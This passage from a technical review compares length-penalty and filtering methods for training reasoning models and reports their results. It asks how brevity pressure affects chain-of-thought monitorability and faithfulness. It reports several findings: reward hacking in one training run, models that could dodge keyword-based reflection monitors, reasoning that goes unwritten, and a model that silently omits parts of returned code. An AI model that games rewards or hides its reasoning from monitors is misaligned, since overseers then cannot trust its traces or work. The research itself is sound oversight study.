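$$r_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens contain the correct answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the original version, the developer lowers $L$ in steps as the model adapts. The standard-deviation problem can't arise with this reward. If every response is correct within the limit, every advantage is zero, so the reward doesn't push the responses to become even shorter. If some exceed the limit, they differ from the others in correctness.

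Such a limit can still make responses much shorter than $L$. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens, its average reasoning on MATH-500 fell from 5,497 tokens to 1,061. The training problems came from the AIME and similar competitions and were harder than most in MATH-500, so a model that learned to be just brief enough to solve them within 4,000 tokens could write much shorter solutions to easier problems.

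### Savings on newer models

Most results from early 2025 come from DeepSeek's small distilled models, which had not been trained with reinforcement learning themselves and whose reasoning was much longer than necessary. In October 2026, Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared ThinkPrune, the group length reward and L1-Exact on three models that already reason well: Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think. They trained each model with each method on the same 2,223 competition problems, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of reasoning tokens.

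| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92%, 4,406 | 89%, 5,497 | 92%, 5,050 |
| ThinkPrune | 91%, 1,781 | 93%, 1,061 | 93%, 3,410 |
| Group length reward | 91%, 855 | 90%, 893 | 90%, 1,467 |
| L1, 512 tokens requested | 68%, 347 | 69%, 436 | 68%, 1,231 |
| L1, 1,000 requested | 70%, 429 | 75%, 752 | 71%, 1,292 |
| L1, 3,000 requested | 87%, 2,687 | 87%, 2,474 | 67%, 1,422 |

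The group length reward shortened the reasoning by 71% to 84% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. On a separate benchmark, MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU), accuracy fell by two to four points with the group length reward and by one to three with ThinkPrune.

L1 did much worse at similar lengths. Qwen3-4B scored 75% with 752 tokens under L1 and 90% with 893 under the group length reward. One likely reason is that L1-Exact spends the same number of tokens on every problem, while the group length reward lets the model decide which problems need more. L1-Max, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test, might have narrowed the gap. Length control also failed to transfer to Olmo3-7B, whose reasoning grew by only about 200 tokens when the request rose from 512 to 3,000. (The L1 results for Qwen3-8B rest on 100 problems, not the full 500.)

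These savings are weak evidence of how well the reasoning can be overseen. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that faithfulness fell in most settings, even where accuracy did not, while monitorability was mostly preserved.

### Sparing the hard problems

Several later designs try to shorten easy answers while leaving hard ones alone. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, use the length of a response as a sign of difficulty. Their Powered Length Penalty is really a bonus for short correct answers:

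$$r_i=c_i\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{n_i^{\gamma}}\right)$$

With $\alpha=4$ and $\gamma=0.5$, a correct response of 300 tokens receives a reward of 1.231 and one of 600 tokens receives 1.163, a difference of 0.068. Between 7,000 and 10,000 tokens, the difference is only 0.008. Under Arora and Zanette's reward, the difference would be about the same in both ranges. Ling and colleagues also train with RLOO. If they used GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, an all-correct group of long responses would face as much pressure to be shorter as one of short responses, which would defeat the purpose of the design.

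They trained DeepSeek's distilled models on GSM8K and ran Arora and Zanette's method for comparison.

| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 76.5%, 720 tokens | 82.9%, 5,446 | 27.7%, 15,643 |
| 1.5B, Arora and Zanette | 85.4%, 702 | 83.2%, 3,641 | 33.3%, 15,087 |
| 1.5B, Powered Length Penalty | 86.3%, 411 | 85.1%, 3,606 | 33.7%, 13,327 |
| 7B, original | 92.6%, 1,629 | 92.4%, 4,141 | 54.7%, 12,816 |
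| 7B, Arora and Zanette | 89.2%, 226 | 90.7%, 2,329 | 48.7%, 9,721 |
| 7B, Powered Length Penalty | 90.1%, 218 | 91.3%, 1,906 | 55.7%, 9,056 |

On the larger model, the Powered Length Penalty preserved accuracy on the AIME, while Arora and Zanette's method lost six points. It nevertheless shortened responses to these hard problems more, by 29% against 24%. Both methods gave the largest proportional savings on GSM8K and the smallest on the AIME. Training used only easy questions with a limit of 2,000 tokens, so neither model was trained at the lengths where the two formulas differ most. The table shows only one setting of each method, and a smaller $\alpha$ would probably have reduced the accuracy loss with Arora and Zanette's method.

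Length is an unreliable sign of difficulty because a model can write a long response to an easy problem. A model that writes 7,000 tokens about a simple sum gets the light penalty meant for hard problems, and shortening the response to 6,000 tokens barely increases its reward.

ALP, short for Adaptive Length Penalty, judges difficulty by how often the model succeeds. In the form that *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* gives, the reward is

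$$r_i=c_i-\beta\,n_i\,\max\!\left(p,\tfrac1G\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of the $G$ responses to the question that are correct. With $\beta=0.0001$ and 16 responses, a response of 4,000 tokens loses 0.4 if the model always solves the question, 0.1 if it solves it a quarter of the time and 0.025 if it never does.

Dividing by the standard deviation undoes this when the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong. If they are all correct, $\beta$ cancels. If they are all wrong, the factor of 1/16 cancels too, so the model gets the full pressure to be brief on the questions the design should spare. Discarding both kinds of group, as DAPO does, prevents this.

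DRPO builds brevity into the weights of the correct responses and leaves the reward alone. Each correct response gets a weight

$$\omega_i=\exp\!\left(\frac{1-n_i/C}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $C$ is the maximum length and a smaller $\lambda$ favours short responses more strongly. The weights are always positive and DRPO normalises them among the correct responses only, so a long correct response gets less encouragement than a short one but never any discouragement. The other rewards in this section, apart from ThinkPrune's, can give a long correct response a negative advantage when most of its group is correct. DRPO therefore avoids the standard-deviation problem altogether.

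### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

Finding out how much shortening is too much requires comparing several penalty strengths, so *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares many trained versions of the same models. On DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers varied the strength of three methods (Arora and Zanette's penalty, ALP and DRPO) and also trained with plain sequence and token averaging. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base with token averaging and ALP. All runs had a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and every version of a model trained for the same number of steps on the same data.

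In most cases, accuracy rose with average response length, peaked at an intermediate length and then levelled off or fell. The clearest example is Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME. The best ALP version reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while token averaging with no penalty reached 19.5% with more than 12,000. The distilled model had a similar peak on all four maths benchmarks and two programming benchmarks. On maths, the peak appeared with all three length-control methods, so it does not depend on a particular method.

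The researchers ruled out reduced learning per step and cut-offs at test time as explanations. Versions with short responses may learn less per step because they process fewer tokens, but the strongest penalties still hurt accuracy when every version trained for the same 576 GPU-hours, which gave the short ones extra steps. The peak also remained with the 64K limit, so cut-offs did not cause it.

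To find out why longer responses did worse, they sampled each problem many times (64 for the AIME) and looked at which answers they got. Sample accuracy is the share of responses that are correct. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. Suppose 24 of 64 responses to a problem give the right answer and no other answer appears more than ten times. Sample accuracy on that problem is 37.5%, but the most common answer is correct.

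A third measure, mode leakage, is the average share of responses that differ from the most common answer:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}(1-p_q)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of problems and $p_q$ is the share of responses that give the most common answer to problem $q$. In the example, leakage is 62.5%.

Mode accuracy kept rising with length even where sample accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. In models that reasoned at greater length, the most common answer was correct on more problems, but individual responses differed from it more often. In three of the four cases that the researchers show in most detail, leakage was U-shaped. It was high for very short responses because no answer clearly dominated, and high for very long ones because many responses differed from the most common answer, even though that answer was usually right. On Qwen3-4B-Base, leakage rose with length.

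The best length therefore depends on whether people take a single response, where moderate reasoning works best, or sample many responses and take a vote, where more reasoning helps. A moderate brevity reward can thus improve single-response accuracy as well as cut costs.

The pattern has exceptions. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME, the hardest of the maths benchmarks, rose with length across the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers suggest that these models had not yet reached the length at which scatter outweighs the gains. A length that suits one set of questions can therefore be too short for a harder one. On the other maths benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B with no penalty matched or slightly beat the best ALP version.

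The study also compares separately trained models, not short and long responses from the same model. A stronger penalty can change what a model learns as well as how much it writes, so the decline at long lengths does not prove that the extra tokens cause mistakes. Leakage describes the decline precisely but does not explain why answers are more scattered when reasoning is longer.

### When length moves in an unexpected direction

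Response length can change for reasons unrelated to a length reward. In preliminary runs for the same study, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses began to get shorter and less accurate when the researchers collected responses to 512 questions at a time and updated the model on 32 questions at a time. When they collected responses to 64 questions and made a single update, responses kept getting longer and accuracy stayed stable.

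A length penalty can even make reasoning longer. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a mixture of maths, science and open-ended requests such as writing tasks. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so a second model scored the responses from −5 to 5. Such graders tend to give longer answers higher scores. Without a length penalty, the answers to open-ended requests grew rapidly while the reasoning before them hardly changed.

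Zeng and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Tencent, added two penalties for open-ended requests. The main one has the same shape as DAPO's soft penalty, but it depends on $d$, the length of the answer minus the length of the reasoning:

$$R_{\text{think}}=\begin{cases}0 & d\le 512\\[2pt] \dfrac{512-d}{1536} & 512<d\le 2048\\[6pt] -1 & d>2048\end{cases}$$

The other subtracts 0.00025 per token once an answer exceeds 1,024 tokens, and a flat 1 beyond 4,096. The sum of the two penalties is doubled in the reward.

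Suppose a model writes a 2,000-token answer after 200 tokens of reasoning. The difference is 1,800 tokens, so the first penalty is −0.84 and the second is −0.5, which together reduce the reward by 2.68. If the model reasons for 1,600 tokens before the same answer, the first penalty disappears and the reward falls by 1. Under this length penalty, the 1,400 extra tokens of reasoning therefore raise the reward by 1.68 points.

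With the penalties, reasoning and answers grew together, and answers stayed shorter than in training without the penalties. This gives a monitor more reasoning to read, but the formula doesn't separate useful reasoning from padding. When Zeng and colleagues trained on open-ended requests alone, still with the penalties, both reasoning and answers began to grow abnormally fast after about 50 steps. They treated this as reward hacking and stopped the run around step 150. Mixing in maths and science questions, whose answers a program could check, kept the growth gradual.

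The opposite can happen too, with reasoning nearly disappearing although the reward never mentions length. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, scored reasoning by how likely it made a known reference answer:

$$r=\log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid q, z)$$

where $q$ is the question, $z$ is the reasoning and $a^*$ is the reference answer. This works for proofs and other long answers that a program can't easily check. They also tested the plain probability, without the logarithm. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens before and after training. The counts include formatting marks, so 5 means no reasoning at all.

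| Model and task | Before training | Log-probability reward | Probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 327 | 299 | 314 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 222 | 381 | 429 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, proofs | 474 | 9 | 470 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, proofs | 226 | 5 | 225 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general requests | 134 | 14 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, general requests | 84 | 17 | 17 |

Under the log-probability reward, reasoning length dipped early in training on MATH and then recovered, but on proofs and general requests it collapsed and did not recover. The probability reward preserved reasoning length on proofs only because the model learned almost nothing. The probability of reproducing a long proof word for word is so small that the reward hardly varies.

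Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the initial drop to a correlation that existed before training. Longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer, so reinforcement learning favoured short reasoning from the start. On MATH, reasoning eventually became useful enough to reverse this. On proofs and general requests it apparently did not, and the trained models predicted the reference answers about as well as models that had learned to answer without reasoning.

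Subtracting reward for every token short of a minimum length and keeping the model closer to its starting point each prevented the reasoning from collapsing, but made the model worse at predicting the answers. Training the model beforehand to reason before answering also kept the length stable, but it performed only as well as answering directly.

The cause remains uncertain. Long reasoning may need more training to become useful. In an earlier study with about ten times as much training, reasoning first did eventually beat direct answering on long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also suggest that a model writing a long answer may have enough room to reason internally while writing, so it does not need to write out its reasoning first. In that case the model would still be reasoning, but almost none of that reasoning would be written down for a monitor to read.

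## Training only on the concise responses

With conciseness filtering, a developer can leave the reward unchanged, sample more responses than training needs, and train only on the short or token-efficient ones. This works within reinforcement learning or as a separate round of supervised training. Unlike a length reward, it doesn't require the developer to decide how much to penalize each token.

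### Group Filtered Policy Optimization

Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025) introduced Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO) in *Sample More to Think Less* after GRPO training lengthened the responses of Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, from about 4,000 tokens to 14,000 in 100 steps. This happened despite token averaging and a reward that already favoured shorter correct answers. The researchers suspect that token averaging penalises long wrong answers more but also encourages long correct ones more. The extra length did not seem to help much. On 72% of the AIME 2025 questions that had both correct and wrong responses, the longer responses were more likely to be wrong.

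GFPO adds a filter to GRPO. The model writes a larger group of $G$ responses to each question, for example 16 where GRPO would use eight. The training code ranks them and keeps the best $k$, either by length, with the shortest first, or by reward per token, which is the reward divided by the length. The advantages are then

$$A_i = m_i\,\frac{r_i-\mu_S}{\sigma_S}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a kept response and 0 for a discarded one, and $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of the kept responses only. A discarded response therefore has zero advantage, like a cut-off response under truncation masking.

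### Eight responses, three kept

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question, earning +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. The table shows the advantages under plain GRPO and under GFPO with each ranking.

| Tokens | Answer | GRPO, all eight | Three shortest | Three best by reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | wrong | −0.58 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 500 | correct | +1.73 | +1.41 | +0.71 |
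| 1,000 | wrong | −0.58 | −0.71 | 0 |
| 1,200 | correct | +1.73 | 0 | +0.71 |
| 1,600 | wrong | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | wrong | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 | wrong | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,000 | wrong | −0.58 | 0 | −1.41 |

The length filter ignores correctness, so it keeps the wrong 300-token answer. Training still makes that answer less likely, so it isn't rewarded for being short. The filter drops the correct 1,200-token answer, which therefore has no effect on training. If the 500-token answer had also been wrong, all three kept responses would have had the same reward, and the model would have learned nothing from a question it had solved. Arora and Zanette's length reward would still have encouraged the 1,200-token solution.

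Ranking by reward per token puts the two correct answers first. Among wrong answers it favours the longest, because dividing a negative reward by a larger number brings it closer to zero. The 4,000-token failure therefore stays in the group and gets the largest penalty. Shrivastava and colleagues credit such penalties with trimming padding that the length filter can't, because that filter gives no training signal past the end of the longest response it keeps.

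The sum of each response's advantage times its length roughly indicates how an update affects length, and it is negative when training favours shorter responses. Here it is about −3,900 for all eight responses, −200 for the three shortest and −4,500 for the three with the highest reward per token. In this group, keeping only the shortest responses removes most of the pressure to be brief, because that pressure came from the long wrong answers.

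### Results on Phi-4-reasoning

Shrivastava and colleagues trained each version for 100 steps, with 64 maths problems per step. GRPO used eight responses per question, and GFPO kept at most eight. The table shows accuracy and average response length in thousands of tokens. Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level maths problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming, which the training did not include.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Shortest 4 of 24 | Reward per token, 8 of 16 | Adaptive, 4 to 8 of 16 |
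|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 64.2%, 10.9 | 72.4%, 14.8 | 70.3%, 13.0 | 69.5%, 12.0 | 70.8%, 12.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 72.2%, 10.1 | 77.7%, 13.3 | 76.5%, 11.3 | 76.4%, 10.6 | 76.6%, 11.6 |
| GPQA | 67.0%, 6.6 | 67.5%, 10.7 | 68.1%, 8.3 | 68.5%, 7.5 | 70.8%, 9.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 84.7%, 9.6 | 86.0%, 12.7 | 87.6%, 10.5 | 87.4%, 10.1 | 88.9%, 11.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.7%, 10.3 | 56.7%, 13.9 | 59.2%, 11.8 | 57.0%, 11.0 | 57.2%, 12.1 |

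The headline figures for GFPO are reductions of 46% to 71% when it keeps the shortest responses and 71% to 85% when it ranks by reward per token. These are shares of the growth that GRPO caused:

$$\text{reduction}=\frac{L_{\text{GRPO}}-L_{\text{GFPO}}}{L_{\text{GRPO}}-L_{\text{before}}}$$

Training on only the shortest 4 of 24 responses undid 46% of the growth in length on AIME 2025, but responses there were only 12% shorter than under GRPO. Averaged over the five tests, responses were about 15% shorter than under GRPO with this filter and 22% shorter when the filter selected for reward per token.

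Shrivastava and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between GFPO and GRPO. On AIME 2025, however, all nine versions of GFPO scored lower than GRPO, by 1.6 to 3.9 points. Their significance test compares accuracy question by question, and because AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, the test could easily miss a real loss of that size. Average accuracy over all five benchmarks stayed within about a point of GRPO's.

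Sampling more responses made a large difference. Keeping the shortest six of eight undid only 5% of the growth in length on average, compared with 30% for eight of 16 and 58% for four of 24. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that the fraction of responses kept controls how strongly training pushes for shorter ones. The relationship isn't smooth, though, since keeping six of 24 undid less of the growth than keeping eight of 24.

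Sampling 24 responses triples the number that GRPO generates, but the number that contribute to the update doesn't rise. As the model's responses get shorter, they also offset some of the extra computation. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that the trade is worthwhile because training happens once, while the shorter responses save tokens every time someone uses the model.

### Keeping more responses to hard questions

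The adaptive version estimates a question's difficulty from the average reward of its 16 responses. It compares that average with those of earlier questions to sort the question into one of four difficulty groups. It keeps the shortest four responses to the easiest questions, six to medium ones, and eight to hard and very hard ones. It is therefore more likely to keep a longer correct solution when correct solutions are rare.

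The adaptive version keeps 6.5 responses per question on average, so the fairest comparison is with always keeping six of 16. It undid 46% of the growth in length across the five tests, while always keeping six undid 36%. On the hardest quarter of AIME 2025, the adaptive version matched GRPO's accuracy (27.0% against 26.6%), but it was slightly less accurate than GRPO on the next hardest quarter. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the questions in that quarter need some of the longer responses that the filter discards.

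The adaptive version undid 38% of the growth on easy AIME questions and 60% on very hard ones, although it filtered easy questions most strictly in training. Shrivastava and colleagues think that brevity learned on easy questions carried over to hard ones. If so, keeping more responses to hard questions in training doesn't guarantee that the model will still write long answers to them.

### Two attempts that made responses longer

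*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect. The researchers used GFPO to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, keeping the shortest eight of 16 responses. Both models wrote longer responses than they did under DAPO with no length penalty, especially late in training. The code logged the average length after filtering, which is the only reason GFPO seemed to shorten responses early on.

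Their explanation is that the filter throws away long wrong answers, so the model never learns to avoid them. The example above supports this, since discarding those answers removed nearly all the pressure to be brief.

*QLPO* (2026) also reports that GFPO made responses longer, and offers another explanation. If the kept responses contain more tokens with negative advantages than with positive ones, the update can make short responses less likely overall. In the example, the three shortest responses contain 1,300 tokens from wrong answers and 500 from a correct one. Weighted by their advantages, the wrong answers still have the larger total, about 920 against 710. The model may then drift towards longer responses, which give it no training signal because the filter removes them. *QLPO*'s proposed method keeps the balance between correct and wrong responses, and changes the weights only among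 the correct responses and among the wrong ones.

Several differences in set-up could explain why GFPO worked for Shrivastava and colleagues. Their reward, for one, fell as correct responses got longer. When every kept response is correct, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards magnifies the effect of length. Filtering for short responses should make all-correct groups more common, because long responses were more often wrong. GRPO with the same reward did not control length, so the filter contributed to the result, but it may only work with a length-aware reward.

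Shrivastava and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from an earlier version of itself. They say the length filter relies on this penalty to make late tokens less likely, but the failed reproduction did not use one. Finally, they stopped training after 100 steps, perhaps before any late growth could appear. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so GFPO's effect on length remains uncertain outside the original set-up.

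### Supervised training on the shortest correct answers

*Kimi k1.5* (Moonshot's Kimi Team, 2025) used a simpler method called shortest rejection sampling. The model answers each question eight times, and the developer fine-tunes it on the shortest correct answer. This is ordinary supervised training, which makes the chosen text more likely. The method excludes short wrong answers from training, but it doesn't penalize the model for long wrong ones.

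The Kimi Team also tried Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response in a pair over the other. The preferred response was the shortest correct answer, and the rejected one was either a longer wrong answer or a correct answer 1.5 times as long. This version therefore also learns from some long responses.

Reinforcement learning with a length reward and a much lower token limit gave the best accuracy for the tokens used, scoring 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting short responses, because the Kimi Team applied shortest rejection sampling to a model it had made by averaging the weights of a long-reasoning and a short-reasoning model. In a separate experiment, training only on the best sampled responses, with no penalty for wrong ones, needed more samples than the team's usual method to reach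 the same accuracy. This suggests that the model learns something useful from wrong responses, although the experiment wasn't about brevity.

In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested the supervised approach on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers per question and trained on the shortest correct one. To get shorter answers, they also sampled 16 more with eight concise examples written by GPT-4o in the prompt, then chose the shortest correct answer from all 32. The fine-tuned model doesn't need the examples. The table shows average accuracy and length in tokens.

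| Training data | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 78.1%, 242 | 46.4%, 480 |
| Shortest correct of 16 | 77.1%, 214 | 47.6%, 433 |
| Shortest correct of 32, half sampled after concise examples | 75.9%, 153 | 47.4%, 364 |

Selection alone shortened answers by only about 12%, and each additional sample helps less. The shortest of 16 random answers is on average near the 6th percentile of length, and the shortest of 256 is near the 0.4th, so taking 16 times as many samples may yield an answer that is only slightly shorter. Munkhbat and colleagues found that the reduction in length grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. Showing the model concise examples written by people shortened its answers more than choosing the shortest of 256 did.

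Munkhbat and colleagues chose the shortest answer separately for each question, so hard questions could still contribute long solutions. Questions that a model never answered correctly dropped out of the training data. After training, the models used 20% to 40% fewer tokens on the two easiest levels of MATH, and the reductions were smaller on harder levels. Wrong answers were still generally longer than correct ones, and the researchers suggest finding a way to end wrong answers early.

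### What the discarded responses contain

A length filter selects responses without regard to their content, so its effect on oversight depends on what long responses contain that short ones don't. None of these studies compared the sentences in kept and discarded responses, so they don't show whether checks, second thoughts or admissions about where an answer came from are over-represented in the discarded ones. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not include a selection method in their tests of faithfulness and monitorability.

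Shrivastava and colleagues had GPT-4o label each sentence in their models' traces as understanding the problem, developing a solution, verifying it or stating the final answer. On AIME 2025, GRPO increased the solution text from 6,500 tokens to 8,300 and the verification text from 1,900 to 3,100. Training on only the shortest eight of 24 responses produced 6,600 tokens of solution text and 2,300 of verification, 20% and 26% less than GRPO. This was still more verification than before reinforcement learning. The amount of text about understanding the problem and stating the final answer hardly changed.

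Some of the lost checking was plainly repetition, which is of little use to a monitor. In one example, the GRPO model computed the area of the same triangle six times, while the model trained on reward per token computed it once. In a similar example from Munkhbat and colleagues, fine-tuning removed a restatement of the question and the announcements before each step but left the calculation intact.

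Neither analysis shows what happens to the rarer remarks that a monitor looks for. None of the four labels covers a model's reasons for choosing an answer, such as a hint in the prompt, and maths problems seldom give a model anything to hide. A 20-token admission of such a reason barely changes how a 10,000-token trace ranks by length, so a length filter would hardly select against it directly. But if models tend to make these admissions during long deliberation, the filter would discard them along with the deliberation. A developer who uses GFPO could check this by labelling admissions in the kept and discarded responses to the same questions, since every training step produces both.

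## What shorter traces leave out

Before length-penalty training, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model worked out 1 + 1 with apples, fingers, a number line, set theory, Python and the Peano axioms for arithmetic. It also considered systems where the answer would be different, such as binary notation and Boolean algebra. After Arora and Zanette trained it with their strongest length penalty ($\alpha=0.4$), its reasoning had three steps: identify the two numbers, add them and state the sum. A reader loses nothing of value here, but on harder tasks it's less obvious whether the missing text was repetitive or helped the model reach the answer.

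Arora and Zanette trained their models only on maths, then also tested them on everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and logical deduction puzzles. On the knowledge questions, the strongest length penalty cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses from 1,172 tokens to 273, and accuracy fell only from 47.7% to 44.5%. On the puzzles, responses fell from 9,246 tokens to 1,326 and accuracy from 45% to 24%. When trained without a length penalty, the model scored 39% on the puzzles, though results varied widely between runs. The small model apparently needed much of the reasoning it had stopped writing on the puzzles. The larger model's puzzle accuracy fell by only about five points.

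### Backtracking and self-checking

A model backtracks when it reconsiders or abandons a line of reasoning. Arora and Zanette found that the mean number of backtracks in a MATH-500 answer fell by two-thirds with the length penalty, from 19.14 to 6.39. But at $\alpha=0.4$, the average MATH-500 answer also became 59% shorter for the larger model and 74% shorter for the smaller one. A model that backtracked just as often per token, but wrote shorter answers, would show a similar drop.

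Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this, but the resulting rate can also be misleading. In the invented example below, a model writes ten answers before training and ten after. Each answer is either short (500 tokens) or long (3,000 tokens).

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 5, with 1 backtrack each | 9, with 2 backtracks each |
| Long answers | 5, with 18 backtracks each | 1, with 18 backtracks |
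| Backtracks per answer | 9.5 | 3.6 |
| Backtracks per 1,000 tokens | 5.4 | 4.8 |

The number of backtracks per answer falls by 62% and the number per token by 12%, but short answers now contain twice as many backtracks as before. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, because the overall rate falls only because there are fewer long answers, which contain the most backtracking.

Something similar may have happened when researchers trained Qwen3-4B on maths with Arora and Zanette's reward in 2026. The word "wait", by far the most common sign of backtracking, became less frequent per token during training. Among correct responses to the same question, the longest usually had a higher rate of "wait" than the shortest, so rewarding brevity also favoured less backtracking per token.

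On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, however, the model trained at $\alpha=0.4$ backtracked about as often per token as one trained without a penalty, among answers that followed a hint in the question. Among short answers, it backtracked more often than either that model or the original. The penalty therefore did not simply teach the model to stop reconsidering, although backtracking fell on maths problems and rose on general-knowledge questions, so differences between the two subjects could also explain part of the contrast. Backtracking may also matter for oversight, because among answers of similar length, those with more backtracking were more likely to include an admission of relying on the hint.

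These comparisons need a control model trained with the same reinforcement learning but without the length reward. Even that training may favour shorter responses. When Arora and Zanette trained the 7-billion-parameter model without the length reward ($\alpha=0$), its responses became about 15% shorter, averaged over three maths tests. When they stopped dividing the loss by response length, as Liu and colleagues recommend, the average reduction was under 1%.

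We also can't tell from a count of "wait" whether the checks were useful. In *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently*, Khullar and Panda report that backtracking can help a model reach the right answer, but that traces can also be compressed or restructured because they contain more computation than required.

### Penalising reflection directly

*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, February 2026) extends Arora and Zanette's reward to account for reflection. Its method, ARLCP (Adaptive Reflection and Length Coordinated Penalty), counts words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in each response. Part of the deduction for a correct answer then depends on this count instead of the number of tokens.

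The total penalty weight is 0.2, divided between reflection and length. Reflection gets 0.05 if a response has up to 40 reflection words, 0.10 for 41 to 80, and 0.15 above 80. Yu, Gao and colleagues describe the number of reflection words as a measure of the problem's complexity, and say the method permits more extensive reasoning on complex problems. However, the formula puts more weight on reflection when a response contains more of it. The weight is also set separately for each response, so two answers to the same problem can count as having different complexity.

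They justify the penalty by noting that correct responses on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contained fewer reflection words than wrong ones. But harder problems elicit more reflection, as Yu, Gao and colleagues also found, and models get more of them wrong, so this difference doesn't show that reflection causes mistakes.

DeepSeek's distilled models were trained with the penalty and tested on five maths benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses became 35% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was also trained with each part of the penalty removed in turn. The changes below are relative to the model before training.

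| Penalty | Average accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection and length, adaptive weights | +5.8 points | −53.1% |
| Reflection and length, weight of 0.1 each | +5.5 | −47.5% |
| Reflection only | +5.6 | −29.6% |
| Length only, weight of 0.05 | +1.4 | −58.1% |

Penalising only the reflection words preserved almost all of the accuracy gain, while penalising only length shortened responses more and gained less. This suggests that a plain length penalty removes some useful reasoning that the word penalty keeps. The table has no reinforcement learning run without either penalty, so it can't show how much of the gain came from discouraging reflection. DeepScaleR started from the same model and trained on the same collection of problems with no length reward, and reached 43% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 34% for ARLCP. It trained for longer and allowed longer responses, but its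 result shows that large gains don't require less reflection.

Reflection words became rarer during ARLCP training, but a keyword count can't show whether the model checks less or just checks without using the listed words. A model could write "this gives a negative length, so the sign is wrong" and avoid the penalty. The correction would still be readable, but a monitor that searches for "wait" would miss it. ARLCP also puts pressure on the trace's wording, whereas an ordinary length reward counts all tokens equally.

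### Cheaper ways of doing the task

Pressure for brevity can also change how a model approaches a task. In one test, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens, which contained only one, "independant". The original model was right in 94 of 100 attempts, usually after reciting and checking every word. After 100 training steps at $\alpha=0.4$, accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the wrong answers, the model had considered the text a paragraph at a time and found no errors.

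The ten-point difference is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test used a single text and compared the trained model with the original one. Without a model trained at $\alpha=0$, the test can't separate the effect of the length reward from that of reinforcement learning on maths.

At the start of its reasoning, the model chose to work by paragraph instead of word by word. It seems to have learned to pick an approach that needs fewer tokens, as well as to write each step more briefly. It could still work word by word, and did so when asked to think step by step. A monitor could also see the shortcut, because the trace shows the model inspecting whole paragraphs without checking each word.

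The second task was harder to monitor. The model received the code of a class and had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that used the method, and return the complete class. The researchers compared three models: the original, one trained for 100 steps without a length penalty, and one trained for 100 steps at $\alpha=0.4$ and then 60 at $\alpha=0.6$. Each model made 50 attempts at each task.

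On two of the tasks, the model with the length penalty did much worse. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying the class, but often stopped just before the place where the old method had been and left out the rest. None of the missing methods needed a change, so the model had skipped only the copying. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method did need editing, the drop in performance disappeared.

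The model thus did the part of the task that required thought, but the code it returned was incomplete and would fail if anything used the missing methods. A second model that read the chain of thought couldn't detect any decision to leave them out. Perhaps the model made no such decision while reasoning and stopped early when it wrote the answer. If so, even a complete and accurate trace would not have mentioned the omission. Testing the returned code or comparing it with the original would easily catch it.

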